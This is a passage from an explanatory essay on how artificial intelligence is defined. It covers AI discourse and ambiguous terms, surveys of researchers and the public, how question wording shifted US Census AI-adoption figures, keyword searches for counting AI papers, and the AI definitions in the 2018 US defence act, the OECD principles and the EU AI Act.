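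The article is based on a close reading of 31 English-language texts, mostly from the year after ChatGPT came out. Thirteen are by enthusiasts for AI, ten by people who fear catastrophe and five by critics of both, while three present several views. Both the enthusiasts and those who fear catastrophe tend to speak of AI as an agent, as something that affects "humanity" as a whole, and as something arriving so fast that people must act at once.

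According to the article, this way of talking makes it harder to see that some groups will lose more than others, and urgency leaves the decisions to experts and companies. The article covers texts chosen for their range and influence, so its numbers don't show how common each view is.

The article also argues that the claims about speed lack a technical basis, but this part is out of date. It cites findings that GPT-4, a model from 2023, did much worse on programming problems published after its training, and says that models perform poorly on anything very different from their training data. Models have since solved problems that no person had solved, so they can't have been repeating answers they were trained on. The people who said in 2023 that AI was advancing fast were mostly right.

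The political argument doesn't depend on that evidence. In an emergency, people tend to hand decisions to whoever looks competent, whether or not the emergency is real. But if it is real, slowing down also does harm. The article says that people should decide collectively what to do, but doesn't explain how a parliament could decide in time.

### Words with two meanings

Suchman thinks promoters benefit from a term with no clear meaning. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) think promoters also benefit from terms with two meanings. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings, which is normal and usually harmless. Polysemy becomes strategic when it lets speakers retreat to a technical definition, as the first section described. The paper calls the AI version "glosslighting".

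One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which researchers got better answers from a language model by having it write out intermediate steps. The text leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but the title says, without quotation marks, that the method elicits reasoning, and later technical reports adopted the word. The term "agent" is a similar case. Google describes its agents as software with reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy, but in technical terms an agent is a program that generates text, uses it to call other tools, stores the results and repeats this loop until it meets a stopping condition.

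An ambiguous word, audiences who understand it differently and institutions that reward excitement are enough to produce the effect, even if nobody lies. LaCroix and colleagues still hold researchers responsible because the misunderstanding is foreseeable, and they don't think a footnote or quotation marks are enough of an excuse.

They accept that some borrowed words are useful. "Reward" went from research on animal learning into computer science, then back to neuroscience, where it helped explain what dopamine neurons do. Until the 1990s, they say, it was mostly experts who used such words, and they knew the limits of those words.

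Their own vocabulary has the same problem. "Strategic" ordinarily means deliberate, but they define it to require no intention. "Glosslighting" deliberately recalls gaslighting, though a footnote explains that the psychology is probably different. This shows how hard the standard is to meet, since almost any memorable technical term borrows something from an ordinary word, but it doesn't refute their argument.

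How far apart the two meanings are matters more, and it varies. "Hallucination" suggests faulty perception, but a chatbot that makes up a citation isn't perceiving anything. "Reasoning" was a generous word for the intermediate steps of early chatbots, but is fairly ordinary for a system that finds valid proofs.

LaCroix and colleagues recall a test that the AI researcher Drew McDermott proposed in the 1970s because he was annoyed by programmers who labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. This is a good test because the programmer could succeed or fail.

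### The credit score and the chatbot

The credit score is based on the records of the lender's past borrowers, who did not intend to help create a formula. Those records omit people who have never borrowed and applicants the lender refused. The lender also decided what counts as a default, perhaps a payment that is ninety days late.

The records can be wrong even when the calculation is correct. The hypothetical lender in the first section gave an applicant with two missed payments and five years in the same job an 18 per cent probability of default. Suppose the applicant missed one of those payments because the lender had sent the bill to an old address. With one missed payment, z would be −3 + 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, and the probability would be about 8 per cent. Only someone who checks where the records came from will find the mistake.

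On the other hand, the material inputs Crawford describes hardly matter for a credit score. An ordinary laptop can fit a logistic regression, and nobody needs to label the data because it already records whether borrowers repaid. The credit score gives the lender a good deal of power but uses almost no electricity. If AI is an industrial formation of mines, data centres and hidden workers, the credit score is at most a very small part of it.

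The chatbot depends on all of those things. Its developers trained the language model on text from the web, and Bender reports that the developers of several leading models also used libraries of pirated books. Many of the people who rated its answers earn very little and have no job security, but some are doctors, lawyers and engineers. Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI laboratories, had annualised revenue of $500 million in late 2025 and a valuation of $10 billion.

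Other people rate answers without pay on public comparison sites. Bender also cites an estimate that data work makes up 80 per cent of the effort in a machine-learning product, though it dates from 2020, before the current chatbots. When a company says its chatbot has learned to be polite, it is partly describing the choices of many people, some of them badly paid, who preferred the polite answers.

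None of this determines whether either tool works. The criminal detector would still be useless if its makers had paid everyone well and asked permission for every photograph, and a chatbot that learned from pirated books may give correct advice about a tenancy. But the origin of the data does suggest where to look for failures. If a lender's records include few self-employed people, the score may be wrong about them, but checking this requires following self-employed borrowers for a few years and comparing the predictions with what they repaid.

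Bender wants this kind of testing too. She cites work by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that most research and regulation on AI, including work on its ethics, assumes that the systems do what their makers claim. That criticism also applies to scholars who study only where the data came from. But a lender that had tested its score thoroughly would still have to explain to the applicant with the old address why a payment the lender had mishandled counted against them.

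## What surveys show about who means what

The definitions so far come from people who study or write about AI. Finding out how many people share each one takes a survey, and its designers have to decide whether to define AI for respondents. Respondents may answer about different things if they aren't given a definition, but the wording of a definition affects their answers.

### Researchers and policy documents

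Krafft and colleagues made the most direct comparison between groups, using Russell and Norvig's grid, which sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or behavior and whether the standard is human or ideal. In May and July 2019 they ran two online surveys of AI researchers, recruiting mainly through international and university mailing lists. They kept only respondents who called themselves AI researchers or had published at one of five leading conferences, which left 98 people in one survey and 86 in the other.

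The 98 researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies, but no definition of AI, and rated how strongly they agreed that each was based on AI. The table gives the share who agreed at least somewhat.

| Technology | Share who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Number-plate reader | 80% |
| Software that compares a face with police booking photographs | 74% |
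| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Krafft and colleagues are generous in seeing a large degree of consensus here on everything except the Roomba. Binoculars and an infrared camera are easy cases, and one in five researchers would not call a number-plate reader AI. An inspector enforcing a rule on AI would find that a lot of disagreement about such a common device.

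Eighteen of the 98 then accepted an invitation to write their own definitions. Thirteen of these definitions (72 per cent) described ideal thinking or behaviour and did not compare machines with people. Two of the researchers sorted the definitions separately and at first agreed on only ten of the 18 (56 per cent). They settled the rest by discussion. Some of their disagreements may have been over whether a definition described thinking or behaviour, which would not affect the 72 per cent. But only 18 people volunteered, and even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a half to nearly nine-tenths.

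The survey of 86 researchers gives better evidence. Given four example definitions, one for each cell of the grid, 65 per cent chose an ideal-type definition as the best. When asked which of the four categories mattered most, 66 per cent chose an ideal type, so the result doesn't depend on how the examples were worded. Both surveys gave similar results when Krafft and colleagues repeated them with people recruited through social media and their own contacts.

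About a third of the AI researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues preferred to define AI by comparison with people. Latanya Sweeney's 2003 count of the works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook suggests a much smaller share, since she put 99 per cent of them in the ideal row. A different textbook might have given a different figure, because she also found that textbooks published only a few years apart shared few references. The two results are compatible in any case, because Sweeney classified research and Krafft and colleagues asked for opinions. A researcher can work on programs that plan delivery routes optimally and still define AI as getting computers to do what people do.

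To study policy definitions, Krafft and colleagues analysed 40 English-language documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title, taken from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Governments, campaign groups and companies wrote the documents. Fifteen of them made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57 per cent compared AI with human thought or behaviour. A committee of the British House of Commons, for example, described tools that "simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification". Krafft and colleagues also searched for the word "human", a check that needed no judgement. It appeared in 62 per cent of the policy definitions and 28 per cent of the researchers'.

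They conclude that policymakers think of AI as human-like and may therefore worry about future machines while neglecting the software already in use. One weakness of the comparison is that it infers policymakers' views from documents. Nobody showed policymakers the four example definitions or asked them to rate the six technologies. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote some of the documents, and people drafting public documents tend to use comparisons the public understands. The same person might define AI differently in a procurement rule.

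The conclusion about future machines is also out of date. In 2019 a definition based on human abilities mostly described machines that didn't exist, but it now fits chatbots that millions of people use every day. Such a definition still tends to miss number-plate readers and credit-scoring software, so Krafft and colleagues' worry about neglected software remains reasonable. They recommend the OECD's definition partly because it covers number-plate readers.

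### Other people's definitions

The best evidence about officials comes from Seattle. Krafft and colleagues report an earlier study there, by three of them, in which government employees did not regard number-plate readers or booking-photo software as AI or machine learning. Most of the AI researchers in the 2019 survey said that both were AI.

The officials had understandable reasons for not counting the license plate reader as AI. They knew it as a camera that reads plates, and machines have been reading printed characters for decades. But if the city council asked every department for a list of its AI systems, the police could honestly leave out the cameras. Krafft and colleagues point out that officials then can't tell which systems a new law covers.

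Members of the public describe AI differently again. Krafft and colleagues cite a 2019 British survey in which 85 per cent of respondents had heard of AI. Of the 622 who described it, 261 mentioned computers that do things like learn, think or make decisions, and 155, about a quarter, more or less equated it with robots, which none of the report's five systems resembles.

Organisations still make rules about AI without defining it. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) examines the AI policies of European news organisations and universities, which mostly concern tools that generate text or images, and notes that exact definitions are rare. A newsroom can probably ban articles written by a chatbot without defining AI. A rule that journalists must declare any use of AI is harder to follow without a definition, because they have to guess whether it includes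 the spelling checker.

### One survey, two questions

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and sends each one the questionnaire every twelve weeks for a year. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", giving machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions".

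The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the share of firms that reported using AI rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent. Very little of that increase can reflect new use, because firms don't adopt a technology that fast. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share then stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026.

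The bureau had found out what was wrong by interviewing respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a post by a company that sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, quotes the bureau's explanation. Some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question wasn't for them. Others answered no, then mentioned that they used AI for hiring or accounting.

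The old question also asked about production, one of the business functions where AI is least common. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of the businesses that use AI use it for sales and marketing, 45 per cent for strategy and business development and 41 per cent for IT, with production near the bottom.

The effect of the wording differs between industries, so multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would not correct them. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, calculates that the reported rate rose by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. "Producing goods" has a clear meaning in manufacturing, so firms that used AI in the office but not on the assembly line probably answered no.

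The bureau's better question caused a break in its data series, and Ramp says that one Census economist opposed the change for this reason. The old wording also persists on a poster by Bonney and colleagues, most of whom work for the bureau. The note under the charts still describes current AI use as use in producing goods or services, although the latest figures come from the new question.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that lists eight technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. Across Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied this relationship to the 7 per cent of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34 per cent used it for some purpose. The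 October 2025 figure of 10 per cent would have led them to predict 45 per cent, but the share measured by the new American question was 17 per cent.

The restriction to production therefore explains only part of the difference. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but leaving them out of the American figures changes little. The economists suspect that the European survey finds higher rates because it lists specific technologies. A manager who would say no to "AI" may say yes to "speech recognition" because the firm's telephone system uses it. They note that Census supplements with longer lists of technologies or business functions also found higher rates.

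This affected research as well as headlines. Several early papers took the low American figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and economists then wondered why workers were so far ahead of their employers in using AI. The St. Louis Fed calls this gap "mostly illusory".

### From 18 to 89 per cent

The consultancy McKinsey reports a much higher figure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 89 per cent of respondents say their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau's new question is worded almost the same way, so wording can't explain much of the gap. The table shows both figures with others from about the same time.

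| Figure | Share of what | Who or what supplies the answer | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | US firms, December 2025 | A respondent at each firm (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function |
| 32% | US workers, by employer, November 2025 to January 2026 | The same survey, weighted by employment | The same |
| 41% | US workers, November 2025 | The workers | Generative AI at work |
| 46.6% | Businesses in Ramp's data, December 2025 | Payment records | Spending on AI products |
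| 78% | US workers, by employer, November 2025 | Senior executives | The firm has adopted AI |
| 89% | Respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Staff at all levels, many of them executives | Regular use in at least one function |

Several of these can be true at once. Imagine ten firms, nine with 10 workers each and one with 270. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI. Then 20 per cent of the firms use AI, but 280 of the 360 workers, or 78 per cent, work for a firm that does. If 150 workers use it themselves, then 42 per cent of workers use AI. The real economy is even more lopsided. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms and employ 56 per cent of the workers.

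Such differences in who is counted don't seem to explain most of the variation, though Allen thinks they probably do. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the rate rose from 18 to 32 per cent when the Census Bureau's researchers weighted their own survey by employment. The executives' survey, also weighted by employment, gave 78 per cent at about the same time, so weighting closes 14 points of a 60-point gap.

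The rest must come from the questions and the people who answer them. Executives may know more about their firms than the people who fill in the Census form, about one in ten of whom answer "do not know". Executives may also feel that they ought to be using AI. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still assume the Bureau is asking only about substantial use.

The executives' survey also gives a lower figure for a narrower term. Based on the same people's answers in the same month, 78 per cent of workers were in firms that use AI, but only 54 per cent were in firms that use large language models. The workers' survey asks only about generative AI, so a police department whose only AI was a number-plate reader would count as using AI in some rows of the table but not in others.

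McKinsey's figure is the least comparable. It is a share of the 1,719 people who answered an online survey, more than a third of whom work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which does not give small firms more weight. People who answer a consultancy's survey about AI are probably also more interested in it than most. The nearest official figure is 37 per cent, the Census Bureau's rate for American firms with at least 250 employees.

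McKinsey has also changed its definition several times. To count as an adopter in 2017, an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it had to have built at least one AI capability into its processes or products. From 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 it has had to use AI regularly in at least one function. The reported rate fell from 58 per cent in 2019 to 50 per cent in 2020, when the definition changed. McKinsey discloses these changes in a footnote to its chart, but the chart shows a single line, and people who quote the trend usually leave out the footnote.

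Ramp looks at what businesses pay for instead of using questionnaires. It admits it probably misses firms that use Google's models free with their office software. It would also miss the chess program and any credit score a bank built for itself. Its data come from its own customers, which are unlikely to be typical businesses.

### Counting papers

Measuring how much AI research a country produces requires deciding which papers are about AI. Because there are millions of candidate papers, the definition takes the form of a search.

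The simplest search looks for the phrase "artificial intelligence". *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) found 24,807 records this way in two indexes of the Web of Science, a large database of academic publications. This search missed many relevant papers, because a paper about neural networks needn't mention AI, so Liu, Shapira and Yue built a longer query in steps.

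1. They chose ten core terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "neural net" and "expert system".
2. They collected 204 further candidate terms from the keywords of papers that were clearly about AI.
3. For each candidate they calculated a hit ratio, the share of papers containing the candidate that also contained a core term.
4. They accepted terms with a ratio of at least 70 per cent and rejected those at 30 per cent or below. In between, they read 25 abstracts of papers that the core terms had missed and accepted the term if most were about AI.
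5. They added everything in the journals that the Web of Science itself classifies under artificial intelligence.

"Logistic regression" appeared in 177,869 articles published between 2010 and March 2020, of which 3,620 also contained a core term. That is a hit ratio of 2 per cent, so Liu and colleagues rejected the term. This was sensible, since including it would have added a huge number of ordinary medical studies to the count of AI papers. They accepted "rule-based system" because its hit ratio was 36 per cent and 21 of the 25 abstracts were relevant.

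This reverses what most people would expect of the benefits program and the credit score. A paper that describes the benefits program as a rule-based system counts as AI research, while a paper on credit scoring with logistic regression doesn't, unless it uses another accepted term or appears in an AI journal. If the lender switches to a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, the paper counts. The term "decision tree" alone doesn't qualify a paper, because only 11 of the 25 abstracts were relevant.

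"Game tree" and "heuristic search", the natural terms for the chess program, both fell below the 30 per cent cut-off. So did "computer vision", at 28.7 per cent, and it was rejected without anyone reading abstracts. A slightly lower cut-off would have let it reach the reading stage, and could have brought in some papers on number-plate readers. "Chatbot" did reach that stage but was rejected because only eight of 25 abstracts were relevant. Few people would accept that result today, so a query like this needs a date.

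Liu and colleagues also rejected the abbreviation "AI" because it has many other meanings, including avian influenza and artificial insemination. More than 10,500 publications contain both "AI" and "artificial insemination".

The rule favours established vocabulary. A term passes easily if the people who use it also use the ten core terms. A community that does similar work under another name, as Newell and Simon did with "complex information processing", will have a low hit ratio however close its research is to AI.

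Different search methods can identify very different sets of papers as AI. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared three methods on English-language articles published since 2010. A keyword search found 1.08 million AI papers. A method from the publisher Elsevier, which combines keywords with machine learning, found 1.42 million. The paper's own method, which uses a language model to recognise AI papers, found 1.73 million. Only 504,000 papers were found by all three methods, 18.8 per cent of those found by at least one.

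Governments use such counts to judge who is ahead. Murdick and colleagues found that China's share of the most-cited 1 per cent of each year's AI papers overtook that of the United States in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, had projected that this would happen in 2025. The two groups identified AI papers differently, with an overlap of only 29 per cent, but they also assigned papers to countries differently and used different citation data. The result also varied by branch of AI, as China overtook the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not done so in language processing.

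Murdick and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed the others. However, they compared the methods on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work and label its subject, and they had trained their language model to identify AI papers from the same kind of labels, so it was likely to do well. They acknowledge that people could disagree about which experts a method should rely on, and they recommend adapting the definition of AI to the question.

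Other counts depend on similar choices. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, relied on Elsevier, which defined the field by a training set of about 1,500 publications. The AI Index did not help choose the keywords, and it asked everyone who produces such counts to be open about their methods. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) reviewed 20 bibliometric studies of AI. Some searched a set of journals and conference proceedings, and others searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence".

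Even a search for definitions depends on such choices. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) looked for papers that define those two terms and found 864 in the database Scopus, 113 in the Web of Science and 16 in IEEE Xplore, an engineering library. To remove irrelevant results, it excluded papers with keywords such as "diagnosis", "students" and "fairness". This reduced the reading but probably removed many definitions from medicine, education and critical data studies. Finding out what academics in general mean by AI would require a different search.

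### Asking the public what it will accept

Surveys of attitudes usually give people a definition. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two samples weighted to represent the Swiss population, one of 1,514 people surveyed in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and one of 1,488 surveyed in the summer of 2023, after it. Respondents judged seven uses of AI, from detecting fake news to deciding on loans and the release of prisoners. Across these uses, the share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and the share that wanted only humans to decide rose from 18 to nearly 26 per cent.

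Beforehand, everyone read that AI meant software that "learns from data" and can then make decisions or predictions. The examples included voice assistants, self-driving cars, product recommendations and facial recognition. They were told to think of systems in use today and their obvious further developments, and to leave out "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

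Under this definition, the credit score is AI, but the benefits program and the chess program are not. This makes the question about loans odd, because lenders have used statistical formulas to judge credit histories for decades, but a respondent who had just read about self-driving cars might imagine something much newer. Someone who objects to AI deciding on loans may not object to the formula that already scores their own applications.

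Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may not all have had the same idea of AI, and suggest that part of the change between 2022 and 2023 may reflect a change in what people understand by the term. Using the same wording in both years makes the comparison fairer but can't rule this out, because respondents in 2023 had probably heard of ChatGPT and may have thought of it whatever the text said. The researchers also worry that calling more advanced systems "unrealistic" implied that fears about them were silly, which could have made people reluctant to express such fears.

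The word "unrealistic" would cause more confusion now. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so a respondent could reasonably wonder which systems the text excludes. If Baumann and colleagues ran the survey again, they would face the same choice as the Census Bureau. They could keep the outdated text so that the results stay comparable, or update it and lose the comparison.

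They suggest that researchers test how much the definition affects survey answers by randomly varying what respondents read and comparing the results. One group could read the Swiss text, another a text that mentions chatbots, and a third no definition.

### What to report

The Census figure shows how much detail readers need to interpret a claim such as "18 per cent of American businesses use AI". A more useful report would state that 18 per cent of American employer businesses outside farming told the Census Bureau in late 2025 that they had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, with every firm counted equally. It would also state that the question named no specific uses, whether it gave examples of technologies, and that only about one business in ten responded.

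The exact question matters most, along with any definition or examples that respondents saw, because a small change in wording can nearly double a result. The unit and the weights come next, and then who answered and how the researchers found them. For a count of papers, the equivalents are the full search query, the database, the date of the search and the rule for assigning papers to countries. Murdick and colleagues also recommend publishing examples of what counts as AI and what doesn't. A few borderline cases, such as logistic regression, are more informative than dozens of obvious ones.

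An organisation that has to change a survey question can put the old wording to half its sample and the new wording to the other half for a few rounds. That would measure the effect of the change in each industry and let economists link the two series. Someone who counts papers can run two or three reasonable searches and publish the range. The finding that China overtakes the United States is solid if it holds in every version, and readers should know if it holds in only one.

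Surveys could also use Krafft and colleagues' list of technologies. If researchers, officials, managers and the public all said whether a number-plate reader, a credit score and a robot vacuum cleaner were AI, their answers to other questions would be much easier to compare. But each extra question adds to the burden on respondents, so a survey that nine in ten businesses already ignore can add only a few.

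## Law that defines AI by what it can do

A bad definition of AI in a survey produces a misleading figure that can be corrected later, but in a law it makes some firms pay for unnecessary checks and lets others skip checks that legislators wanted. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report notes that a tool falls outside much of the Act if it isn't an "AI system".

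A legal definition has to make clear in advance which cases it covers. A company designs a product long before an inspector or judge sees it, and it can hardly follow a law if it learns only in court that the law applied.

The definition must also stay usable as technology changes, because legislators work slowly. The EU's AI Act was proposed in 2021, and its rules take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, more than a year after the proposal. In the United States, Congress traditionally let government agencies interpret terms and update them, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, greatly weakened the agencies' authority, as Garcia and Tursman explain in the handbook *Defining Technologies of Our Time* (2026).

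These two demands conflict. A company can more easily tell whether a law covers it if the law lists techniques, but such a list goes out of date. A description of abilities lasts longer and leaves more room for argument. Garcia and Tursman give an example from telephone law. American drafters had in mind voice calls that each held a line open, so nobody was quite sure how to classify networks that split data into packets.

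Legislators mostly define AI by its abilities, and they copy definitions from one another. Garcia and Tursman trace almost every legal definition of AI to one of four sources. Two of these sources, an American defence act and an OECD text, define AI by what it can do. The other two start from decisions about people or from general-purpose models.

### Five definitions in one American law

The first American federal law to define AI was the defence authorisation act for 2019, enacted in August 2018. Its definition, in section 238, includes five things, and a system needs to fit only one of them. The table shortens the wording and sets it beside Russell and Norvig's grid.

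| Limb | What it covers | Nearest cell of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that do tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from data | None |
| 2 | Systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or communication, among other abilities | Behaving like people |
| 3 | Systems designed to think or act like a human | Thinking or behaving like people |
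| 4 | Techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task | Thinking like people |
| 5 | Systems designed to act rationally, which achieve goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning and acting | Behaving ideally |

Mark Dalton, a computer scientist at the think tank R Street, connects the fifth limb of the definition to Russell and Norvig in his commentary *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. Russell and Norvig had offered the cells of their table as rival answers and argued for one of them. Congress joined them with an "or", so its definition covers everything that any of them covers.

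All five ordinary systems probably meet this definition. The chess program pursues a goal by planning, the number-plate reader perceives, and the chatbot fits nearly every part of the definition. Logistic regression is a technique that learns from data. Even the benefits program may count, since Dalton thinks the fourth part could arguably cover rule-based systems.

That breadth does little harm because the section put a senior official in charge of coordinating AI across the Department of Defense. If the definition is too wide, the official hears about some programs that don't need attention. Dalton does see a drawback, because managers can relabel ordinary software as AI to win funding. He also reports that courts have not interpreted the definition to any significant extent, which is unsurprising because it places no duties on anyone who might want to sue.

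Congress seems to have regarded the definition as provisional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), it applied only to section 238, which also required the Secretary of Defense to produce another by August 2019. But later drafters kept copying it. Garcia and Tursman say that other laws adopt it unchanged more often than any of the other three sources. Dalton thinks copying causes problems when a definition that suits budgets ends up in regulation, where people need to know exactly who must comply.

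Some of the copying is a mistake. Several federal agencies still wrongly cite the 2018 definition, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Aspen Digital's Defining Technologies of Our Time*, which summarises Nathan Walker's chapter in the same handbook.

The five limbs do not cover how capable a system is. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed to fill that gap by adding a definition of artificial general intelligence alongside them. The term would mean AI systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. Harrigan, a member of the House of Representatives, also wanted the Pentagon to maintain its own definitions of different tiers of such systems.

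### What the OECD changed, and why

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in May 2019 and needed a definition that all its members could accept. It chose to define an "AI system" instead of "AI" because, according to a post on its website, a system is more tangible and gives policy makers something to act on.

The OECD's 2019 text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. Member countries approved a revision in November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The table lists the changes and the reasons the OECD gave for them.

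| 2019 | 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers don't always program the objective directly. A self-driving car may follow traffic rules without any stated aim of protecting lives, and a chatbot picks up objectives from text and from people's feedback |
| "makes" predictions and so on | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The input matters, whether it consists of rules or data and whether people or machines supply it |
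| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "content" added to the list | This makes it clear that the principles apply to systems that generate text, video or images |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | The old contrast implied that virtual environments aren't real |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing in use, and the old wording could suggest a single system whose autonomy rises and falls |

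Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The OECD considers content to be technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so on that reading the 2019 text already covered chatbots. The OECD also removed "human-defined", but according to the post on its website, a system's objectives can always be traced back to a person who began its development.

The change from "makes" to "infers" mattered most, although the OECD's first explanation of it was loose. Under that explanation, a system infers when it computes an output by passing its input through one or more models, as an image classifier does with the pixels of a photograph. Much ordinary software arguably does that too. The post summarizing the OECD's later explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024) adds that "infer how to" also refers to the building stage, when developers derive a model from data or other inputs.

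The OECD did not intend its definition to set the limits of regulation. The post describes AI as a continuum with no clear red line and observes that the public no longer thinks of software that reads printed characters as AI, even though the software still uses textbook AI methods. The definition covers both simple and complex systems, and the OECD advises governments to add their own criteria when they apply it to a particular purpose.

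### The EU's seven elements

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act closely follows the revised OECD text, but it brings autonomy into the main sentence and keeps the "varying levels" wording that the OECD had just dropped as misleading. Autonomy therefore reads like a condition that a system has to meet, whereas the OECD's text describes it as a way AI systems differ from one another.

The Act required the European Commission to explain the definition. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) appeared as a draft in February, and the Commission formally adopted them on 29 July. They divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements.

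| Wording of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | The five systems |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | It runs on hardware and software of any kind, including quantum and even biological computers | All pass |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It produces outputs that no person controls by hand | All pass |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It can learn and change its behaviour in use, but doesn't have to | None needs to |
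| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers have coded its goals, or one can deduce them from its behaviour or assumptions | All pass |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Its developers built it with AI techniques | Disputed |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Its outputs belong to one of these four groups | All pass |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | It acts on physical objects or on digital spaces | All pass |

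The autonomy condition is easy to meet. The Commission excludes only systems that work under full manual control. It accepts systems that, like the benefits program, wait for a person to type in the facts and then produce a recommendation on their own.

The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. A system is adaptive if it learns while in use, so that the same input can later produce a different output. Requiring this would have exempted the number-plate reader and every other product whose behaviour is fixed before sale. Wang, who counts only continuous adaptation as intelligence, would accept that exemption, but a legislator who wants to protect drivers from wrongful stops could not. Developers could also have avoided the law by switching off learning at launch and retraining the product once a year. The OECD post treats adaptiveness as a reason for more checks, because the results of earlier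 tests may no longer hold if a system changes after launch.

The element on objectives is easy to confuse with the Act's separate term "intended purpose". In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, and its intended purpose is to help a particular department do its work. The assistant could meet its objective perfectly and still serve that purpose badly. The distinction matters in practice because the Act's heavier duties depend largely on intended purpose. For example, the Act treats deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk use.

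### Why inference carries the weight

Inference is the only element of the definition that clearly separates a chatbot from a spreadsheet that adds sales tax to a price. The spreadsheet also runs on a machine, works out the total by itself, has an objective and produces a figure that affects what a customer pays. The Commission accordingly calls the capability to infer a "key, indispensable condition" of being an AI system.

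Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's aims, uses "inference" to mean both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". With the credit score, the program infers in the first sense when it calculates that an applicant has an 18 per cent probability of default, and the lender infers in the second sense when it fits the weights to its past loans. The Commission reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase.

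Recital 12 then names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as the techniques that make inference possible. The latter infer from knowledge that people have encoded or from a symbolic description of the task. So although the definition is meant to describe what AI can do, its deciding criterion, inference, depends on how developers built the system.

The second group is hard to reconcile with the same recital's exclusion of systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", because natural persons write the rules in a knowledge-based system. Data Protection Report calls this an apparent contradiction and says the Commission's guidelines have magnified it.

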